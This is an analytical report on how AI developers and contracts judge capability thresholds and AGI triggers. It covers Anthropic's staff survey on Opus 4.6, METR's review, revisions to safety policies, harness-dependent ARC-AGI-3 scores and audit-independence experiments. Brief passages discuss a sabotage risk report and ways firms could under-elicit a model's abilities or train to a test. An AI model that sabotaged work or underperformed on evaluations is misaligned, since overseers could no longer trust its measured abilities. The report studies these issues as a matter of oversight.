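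Survey respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it plan and act). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Several had said other things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic reported the final count as 0 of 16.

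This procedure could only lower the count. If some of the other eleven had been thinking of a harder threshold, nobody would have found out. Anthropic broadly expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company, but it had set no pass mark, so we can't say whether the original five would have been enough.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the questionnaire and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question again, so "0 of 16" was inaccurate. Fifteen people ended up below 50%, and one gave no clear answer. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so people who put the chance at 1% and 49% had to choose the same answer. METR also thought the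 wording might have nudged staff towards low answers, since the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, which is a weakness of the review. METR reports, however, that the company removed nothing and that METR had no reason to think staff had come under strong pressure in the follow-up.

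The blogger thezvi concluded in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its system for making release decisions had broken down. He thought every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic had little to gain from this judgment. If it had found that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, it would have needed a certain standard of security, which was already in place, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote such a report anyway, and put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". Both Anthropic and OpenAI applied most or all of the safeguards that a crossing would have required, although OpenAI had treated a doubtful case as crossed and Anthropic treated one as uncrossed.

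Anthropic also judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its stricter threshold for biological weapons. In a trial with experts, the model still made critical errors that left their protocols unworkable. Anthropic admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had limited access to information about who might build such weapons and what help they would need.

### A milestone that brings no duties

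On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025, Altman had set September 2026 as the deadline, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI attached no safeguards to reaching the goal, and missing it would have been embarrassing.

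OpenAI published a good deal of data with the claim. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labor. But eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded and left out uncertain outcomes. It didn't state what success rate would count as reaching the goal, and it described no outside check.

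The claim could still be true, because the definition is easy to meet. In February, several people in Anthropic's survey said that Opus 4.6 sometimes finished week-long tasks in less than a day with some human help. That sounds much like OpenAI's research intern. Yet Anthropic found that the same model had not crossed its threshold for replacing entry-level researchers, because that threshold required the model to do the whole job without help.

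The contrast between the two companies is weaker evidence about incentives than it appears, because each applied its own definition and both conclusions are defensible. Incentives may have mattered more when the companies wrote the definitions. A company that wants to announce an achievement can choose a goal it expects to reach, and "intern" is a flattering name for a system that still needs close direction.

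*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate warning alongside OpenAI's announcement, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The announcement therefore wasn't simply a boast, and if governments act on such warnings, the milestone might eventually bring duties after all.

### Thresholds that moved

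In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that near-future models could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. On February 24, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, the company replaced the policy that contained this threshold.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer uses the ability to replace an entry-level researcher as a threshold. The nearest threshold is now the ability to fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. As a working test, Anthropic asked whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This threshold is much higher than the old one, but the policy also has a lower threshold for models that could carry out sabotage, and it requires regular public risk reports whether or not a model has crossed any threshold.

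Anthropic has clarified the doubling test twice. In April it said that the rate of AI progress had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity wasn't enough. Staff who answered the February survey estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, so the median respondent had already reported a doubling of productivity.

Rejecting it makes good technical sense because research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time, so doubling researchers' work doesn't necessarily double progress. METR also doubts that people can estimate such gains accurately. A footnote in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an example of doubled progress. If a normal year makes training effectively 9 times larger, through 3 times the computing power and 3 times the efficiency, a year at double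 speed would make it 81 times larger.

The July version also addresses a case in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools double it, so progress continues at its old rate. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect progress that is likely to keep accelerating. That aim is coherent, but it means a company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress didn't speed up. The policy has a separate test for the extreme case, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

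Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Outsiders would find it hard to check a finding about the doubling test, because the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of any acceleration AI caused.

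Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which makes it easier to criticize than a company that revises its rules quietly. These are the main changes that bear on its own burden:

| Date | Change | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A general argument that models are far from a threshold replaces prespecified tests | More room for judgment |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Lighter duty |
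| February 2026 | Promises to delay models depend on competitors; regular risk reports begin | Lighter duty to delay, heavier duty to disclose |
| Early April 2026 | Doubling refers to progress, not productivity | Higher threshold on one reading |
| Late April 2026 | A trust that helps govern the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Heavier duty |
| May 2026 | The threshold for novel biological weapons changes from significant help to replacing scarce experts | Probably a higher threshold |
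| July 2026 | AI-driven gains don't count if overall progress stays level | Higher threshold on one reading |

Most of the changes to thresholds made them harder to cross or left more to judgment, while several changes to procedure made Anthropic more open. We would expect roughly this pattern from a company that wanted to avoid costly duties without hiding its models' abilities. We would also expect it from a company that wrote its first thresholds in 2023, when it knew little about the risks, and then found that some of them described the wrong thing. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the changes alone.

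### The promise to pause

The February rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do once a model becomes dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the older policy as a set of capability levels, the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable at each level, and a commitment to pause. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a competitor without strong safety measures is close behind. Anthropic later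 added that it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic's stated reason is that a single company can't keep the world safe by stopping. If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

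The argument is serious, and a company with no commercial motive could accept it. But the promise no longer applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose most by stopping and when the public might most want somebody to stop. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has a similar weakness. The rewrite also removed the main reason some critics had valued the old policy, which was that it seemed to bind the company in advance. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the old promise was never as binding as some of them had believed.

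### How well the theory of delay fits

OpenAI has twice made findings against its own interests, and it made the first without proof that the model met its definition of the threshold. A simple version of the theory, in which developers refuse to make such findings, is therefore wrong.

The theory fits the evidence better if we also consider how easily outsiders could expose a withheld finding. Once a model is on sale, independent researchers can test whether it writes working attacks, and criminals may reveal that it does by using them. But only a company's staff can see how much of its own research AI does. The findings that went against OpenAI's interests concerned abilities that outsiders could test, while Anthropic's most disputed judgment concerned its own research. This pattern is consistent with the theory, but it comes from a handful of decisions by two companies, and Anthropic's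 uncrossed threshold for biological weapons is a partial exception.

The rewritten policies don't fit the theory's assumption that duties are fixed. A developer that dislikes a duty it wrote for itself can publicly change the duty or raise the threshold instead of withholding a finding, but a firm bound by a contract needs its partner's agreement to do this. A firm might therefore be more tempted to withhold a finding under an AGI clause than under a voluntary safety policy, and these cases may understate that incentive.

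These judgments may also understate the problem, because we know only about the ones companies published. A developer that never tested a model, or kept a dangerous one for internal use, would add nothing to the public record. Companies that publish detailed policies and admit to doubts are probably more careful than the rest, so we can't use what they publish to estimate how often developers in general withhold findings.

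Even for the published cases, nobody has an independent measure of whether the model had crossed the threshold. If Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, Anthropic withheld nothing, and METR's agreement that the risk was very low makes this more likely. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so in principle Anthropic could have waited and checked. But it would first have had to build the tools and scaffolding that the question assumed, and by the end of May it had already released Opus 4.8.

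## Measurement: whether a test fixed in advance can settle the question

Anthropic surveyed its own staff about Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had passed most of the automated tests that should have settled the question. The parties to an AGI trigger might hope to do better by fixing a test in advance, since they would then only have to look up the score.

### What the parties have to fix

A score depends on much more than the system. The parties would need to choose the tasks, a rule for combining the results into one number, and a pass mark. If they wanted to compare the system with people, they would have to say which people, and what tools those people could use. They would have to specify which version of the model counts, what software it can use, how much computing power it gets and how many attempts it is allowed. They would also have to decide who runs the test, and who corrects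 it if some questions turn out to be wrong.

Any of these can decide the verdict, even if they look like minor details at signing. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is an example. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people.

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two very different scores for it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that controls a model's tools and memory. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's private reasoning and summarizing long histories.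 ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a pass mark of 90%, Astra would have passed at every effort level on the Provider Adapter and failed at every level on the Standard harness. With a pass mark of 60%, it would also have passed on the Standard harness, but only at maximum effort.

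OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness was unfair. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products. ARC Prize defends its harness as a consistent way to compare different companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports results from both harnesses.

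Both arguments are reasonable. A customer wants to know what Astra can do as OpenAI sells it, while somebody comparing Astra with its competitors wants the same set-up for all of them. The mistake is to mix the two set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

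A contract would have to specify a test set-up and say whether the harness, the software around the model, is part of the "system". Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that it completed all the levels with a harness built by Nvidia. If any harness counted, a chip maker could trigger another company's AGI milestone by writing better software for that company's model.

It can even be unclear which model to credit with a result. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had helped formalize and verify it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. This distinction would have mattered under OpenAI's 2019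 contract with Microsoft, which defined AGI as a single system.

### The people on the other side of the comparison

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by only the players who completed that level. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

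"Human level" could mean 48% or 100% on the same test. ARC Prize says people can solve all the environments, but that doesn't mean each person can, and OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. If the parties had set the pass mark at 48%, Astra would have passed even on the Standard harness when run at high effort or above. However, OpenAI's estimate comes from the public games, so it may not hold for the hidden ones on which ARC Prize tested Astra.

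ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI based on either score. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that even a near-perfect result wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A contract that used ARC-AGI-3 as its AGI test would therefore rely on it to show something its designers say it can't.

### Choosing which score to report

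The scores in OpenAI's launch post are "the maximum at any effort". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft for journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave almost 100%. The first figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the second matches its result at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher score.

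This made no practical difference to Astra, but it could decide a close case. OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Suppose a system typically scores 78% with a standard deviation of two points, and the pass mark is 80%. It would pass a single run about 16% of the time. If the firm could run the test six times and report the best result, the same system would pass about 65% of the time.

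OpenAI also revised other figures in the launch post, both up and down. It cut Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2%, then changed it back. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score used a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. These may all be honest corrections. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds AI tests, told Forlini that late changes are normal before a launch, but that companies should report what they changed. A contract should require such reporting, and should also fix the number of runs and the rule for combining their results.

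### One system, several verdicts

Even a perfectly run test measures only what its designers meant by AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and counts a total of 100% as AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

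Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets other strengths make up for that zero. Fourati instead raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values give more weight to weak abilities. GPT-5 scores 24% when the result is averaged over all values of *p* between −1 and 1, compared with 58% on the ordinary average as Fourati calculates it.

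With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-5 would pass or fail depending on the formula, with no change in what it can do. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero should make the total zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5 gets 16%. A contract that used this formula would have to specify that number, because the total depends on it.

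Depending on the test, GPT-5 in 2025 looked more than halfway to AGI, nowhere near it, or already better than some professionals. Fourati cites scores on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, of about 10% for GPT-5 at high effort and 18% for the Pro version. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that judges on GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid tasks, usually preferred GPT-5's software work to that of human professionals.

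Google DeepMind uses a scale rather than a single threshold. The scale runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and rates performance separately from the range of tasks a system can do. OpenAI's unpublished "Five Levels" paper took a similar approach. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), DeepMind placed leading language models at "Emerging AGI", the first step, and said no public system had reached "Competent AGI". If a contract adopted the scale without choosing a step, one party could claim that AGI had already arrived and the other could deny it.

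### Whether an economic test would do better

GDPval is the closest of these tests to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. But most of its jobs are done on a computer, so the test is far from representative of the whole workforce, as Transformer notes.

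The tasks are also short. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) puts the median time an expert would need at 2.34 hours. It adds 83 tasks in 36 more occupations, with a median of four hours and more documents to read. Even the combined set would mostly show whether a system can complete desk work that takes an expert a few hours. Somebody would still have to judge how much of the economy consists of such work before concluding that the system can do "most economically valuable work".

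OpenAI reportedly left GDPval out of the Astra launch materials, but Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The ranking only compares models, so it doesn't show that Astra does less than half of paid work. But Astra, which had just scored eight times as high as its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, looked like a step backwards on a test much closer to OpenAI's own definition of AGI. If the payments to Microsoft had still depended on AGI, each company could have cited a test that supported its position.

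Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic tests of AGI because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. This is also a good objection to the profit test for "sufficient AGI", though it matters less if the parties care about the money and use "AGI" only as a label.

### Who controls the definition

Since a definition can decide who pays, the parties should know who wrote it and who can change it. Aguilera Briones proposes auditing this with the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). The framework grades a definition on five qualities, including whether it can be turned into a test and whether its meaning stays stable over time. Separately, it records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can revise the definition.

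| Definition | Who wrote it | Who certifies that a system meets it | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | The Charter doesn't say | OpenAI, with no published procedure |
| DeepMind's levels | DeepMind and co-authors | Nobody beyond the authors | The authors, with no published procedure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Researchers from many institutions | The authors, with their own tests | The authors, except for the underlying psychological theory |
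| ARC-AGI | The benchmark's designers | Open competition and published testing | The designers, in public numbered versions |

OpenAI's Charter definition gets the middle grade on all five qualities, and no definition gets the top grade for stability. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the grades are weak evidence. One person chose the definitions, designed the criteria and assigned the grades, and nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. Aguilera Briones also admits to a professional interest in the framework's adoption. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the grades don't account for Astra. The record of who controls each definition is more useful because anyone can check it against public documents.

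### Tests that break after adoption

A test can look sound when the parties sign and later prove faulty. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

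A contract with a pass mark of 90% could therefore have failed a system that solved every problem correctly, and passed one that remembered the expected answers. OpenAI's audit looked at problems that models often failed, which finds errors that make scores too low but could miss errors that make them too high. Anthropic's follow-up interviews had a similar limitation, since they could only lower the count in its survey.

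FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, needed even more repair. Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier, which originally had 50 problems, now has 43, so each is worth more than two percentage points of the tier's score. If $8 billion a year depended on the result, the losing side would have its own mathematicians check every correction.

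A test can also become too easy. GPT-5 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, while OpenAI reports 95% for Astra. ARC Prize responds to such progress by designing harder tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. This makes sense for research, but it causes problems for a contract. A model that ARC Prize won't call AGI might already have met a trigger tied to ARC-AGI-2. If the trigger were instead tied to whichever version is newest, it might never be met, because a harder version would follow each success. Aguilera Briones adds that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, even though ARC Prize explained its revisions publicly.

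### Training to pass and testing to fail

A firm that wants to pass early can train its model on tasks very similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way, and recommend rephrasing the questions or using new ones of the same kind. A firm can also submit a version of its model that nobody can buy. According to Forlini, Meta denied reports in 2025 that it had done this for its Llama 4 model, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

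A firm that wants to avoid duties has the opposite incentive. It can rely on weak elicitation, testing a model under conditions that don't bring out its full ability, without tampering with the model or lying about the score. A firm in OpenAI's position could have truthfully reported 17.5% for Astra by using ARC Prize's own Standard harness at low effort.

Weak elicitation can also happen by accident. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores until it examined the harness. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort, more context and better software around the model all raised scores on GDPval. There is no public evidence that a firm has used weak elicitation to delay a finding of AGI. Deliberate use would be hard to prove, because the firm could reasonably say that it used the standard settings.

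The right test conditions therefore depend on what a pass would trigger. If a pass ends the firm's payments, the firm will look for the best set-up on its own, and the tester should focus on leaked questions and repeated attempts. If a pass imposes duties, the tester should look for the highest score anyone can honestly get. Outsiders can help, as Nvidia did with Claude Opus 5, but only with models they can use. For an unreleased model, the contract would have to give the tester access and enough computing power.

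### Clear rules that pay too late

Investors in catastrophe bonds have faced the same choice between judgment and measurement. Some of these bonds pay out when a measurement such as wind speed reaches a threshold, whatever the insurer's losses. This makes it easier to tell whether a bond should pay, but a hurricane can destroy a town while the nearest weather station records a wind speed just below the threshold. Insurers call the risk of a mismatch between payout and losses basis risk.

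The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a severe form of this problem. The bank issued them in 2017 to fund poor countries during an outbreak. The bonds would pay only after an outbreak had lasted at least 12 weeks and met fixed conditions on deaths, growth and spread between countries. Covid-19 didn't meet all these requirements until April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization began calling it a pandemic. Nobody could accuse the bank of choosing a convenient moment, and the investors got the terms they had agreed to, but the countries needed the money earlier.

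If the bank had been free to decide, it could have paid in February. But investors would probably have demanded a higher return for the risk that it would pay too readily, and they might have sued when it paid. Fixed conditions avoided both problems, but they created a risk that the money would arrive too late to do much good.

An AGI test involves the same trade-off, but the harm from a mistake depends on what the test triggers. If payments of $8 billion a year end a year late, the firm loses $8 billion to its partner. The two can allow for that risk in the price when they sign, so they may reasonably prefer a crude test to a long lawsuit. If safety duties begin a year late, the people they were meant to protect are not compensated for the delay. Such duties should start automatically when a system passes the test, but a panel should also be able to start them earlier. This makes the start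 date less certain, but it stops a firm from using a failed test as proof that it has no safety duties.

### A test that is harder to bend

Using several tests makes a lucky or rehearsed pass less likely. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and according to AGI Society they would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Suppose a system that isn't AGI has a 50% chance of passing each task, while an AGI has a 90% chance. If the results are independent, the system that isn't AGI passes at least eight about 5% of the time, and the AGI about 93%. Requiring all ten would be a mistake, because the AGI would then fail about 65% of the time.

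The same training often improves many abilities at once, so real results wouldn't be independent and the gain would be smaller. The tasks should therefore differ as much as possible. A puzzle test, a test of long work projects and a test of memory over several weeks would together add much more than three puzzle tests. For safety duties, the parties could set a lower requirement, such as three tasks out of ten, because missing a dangerous system is worse than imposing the duties too soon.

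Hidden tasks make it harder to train for the test. OpenAI published 220 GDPval tasks, so any developer can practise on them, whereas ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden set, but the gap may only mean that the hidden games are harder. A firm that runs the model on its own computers still receives every question the tester sends, so the tester needs new tasks for each attempt. Publishing the old tasks afterwards would let outsiders find mistakes in them.

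The parties also need a process for correcting the test that neither of them controls. An outside body could check a random sample of tasks, including ones the system passed, then correct any errors and regrade the saved answers, so that the firm doesn't get another run. It should publish every change. It could replace a test that is no longer useful for future attempts, but it shouldn't raise or lower the pass mark for a result it has already seen.

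The contract must also say what happens if the parties can't agree on a replacement test. If the trigger lapses, a firm that wants to avoid duties can object to every proposal. If the old test stays in force, a firm that wants to stop paying can block any new test that is harder for its system to pass. It would be safer to let the outside body choose the replacement by a fixed date, even without the parties' approval.

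## Experiments and audit data: whether outside certifiers are independent

Handing a decision to an outside body helps only if that body reports what it finds, but many certifiers earn their income from the firms they certify. The clearest evidence of how this affects their reports comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, then measured how much the factories polluted.

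### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under a system that began in 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

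The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges came back without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
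- In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

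Under the new system, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly one in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it. So the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. Some cheating probably continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

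Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted. Most of the reduction was in waste water and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so a factory slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate findings about AGI would likewise change a firm's behavior only if they had consequences.

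In each year of the experiment, roughly three in ten factories filed no audit, with no significant difference between the two systems. Those that didn't file usually claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them. A panel that only reviews a firm's own declarations has the same weakness, because the firm can avoid review by not making a declaration.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. For example, auditors paid from a central fund would still gain from a reputation for leniency if factories chose them. Raising auditors' pay without checking their readings would still let a factory bribe them.

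The evidence on two parts of the new system, pay for accuracy and rechecks, is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could also explain the jump. Toward the end of the experiment, auditors with a client that the colleges had recently rechecked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, apparently because they realized that somebody might check there too.

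A contract that copied only one part of the reform therefore might not produce the same result. A firm could easily pay an AGI panel a fixed fee, for instance, but the experiment provides no evidence that this would be enough if the firm still chose the panel's members and nobody checked their work.

### Sincere mistakes by people with a stake

An auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows the report is false. AGI findings leave much more room for sincere error, because people have to interpret the evidence as well as report it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to reach judgments that favor oneself without meaning to. They attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. In one series of experiments, volunteers played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit, read identical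 case files and guessed how much a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants'.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, repeated this exercise with 98 business students, who worked in pairs on a $100,000 claim over a motorcycle accident. The judge had awarded $30,560. The students could earn money or points toward their grade by guessing close to the award, but plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. Even so, 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

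Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and just 4% of the pairs failed to settle. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The students who listed weaknesses may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but the remedy takes so little effort that a contract might as well include it. For example, OpenAI's board would have to write the best case that its system fell short of AGI before declaring that it had reached it, and Microsoft would have to write the best case that the system qualified before objecting.

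Professionals are also susceptible. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half read that the company under examination had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

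The difference is modest, but it appeared even though the auditors had no real client and had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Some of them worked out the right accounting for themselves before judging the company's version, but this made no significant difference. Asking an AGI panel to form its own view before it reads the firm's case may therefore help less than one would hope.

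In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues had 112 volunteers act out the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the researchers what they really thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

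Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client did well, and some hoped for more business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. The experiment had only 56 agents and could have missed a moderate effect, so pay may still bias valuations, but the result shows that a flat fee doesn't make people neutral once they have taken a side.

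In a third experiment, which paid every agent a flat fee, agents also underestimated their own bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.6 million, but their valuations averaged $2.6 million below the experts'. Among all agents, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

These results seem to conflict with the Gujarat experiment, where paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, but a pollution auditor can take a reading and the agents had nothing comparable to consult. An AGI finding involves both measurement and judgment. Pay and repeat checks could stop a tester from misreporting a score, but they would help much less when someone has to decide whether that score amounts to "most economically valuable work".

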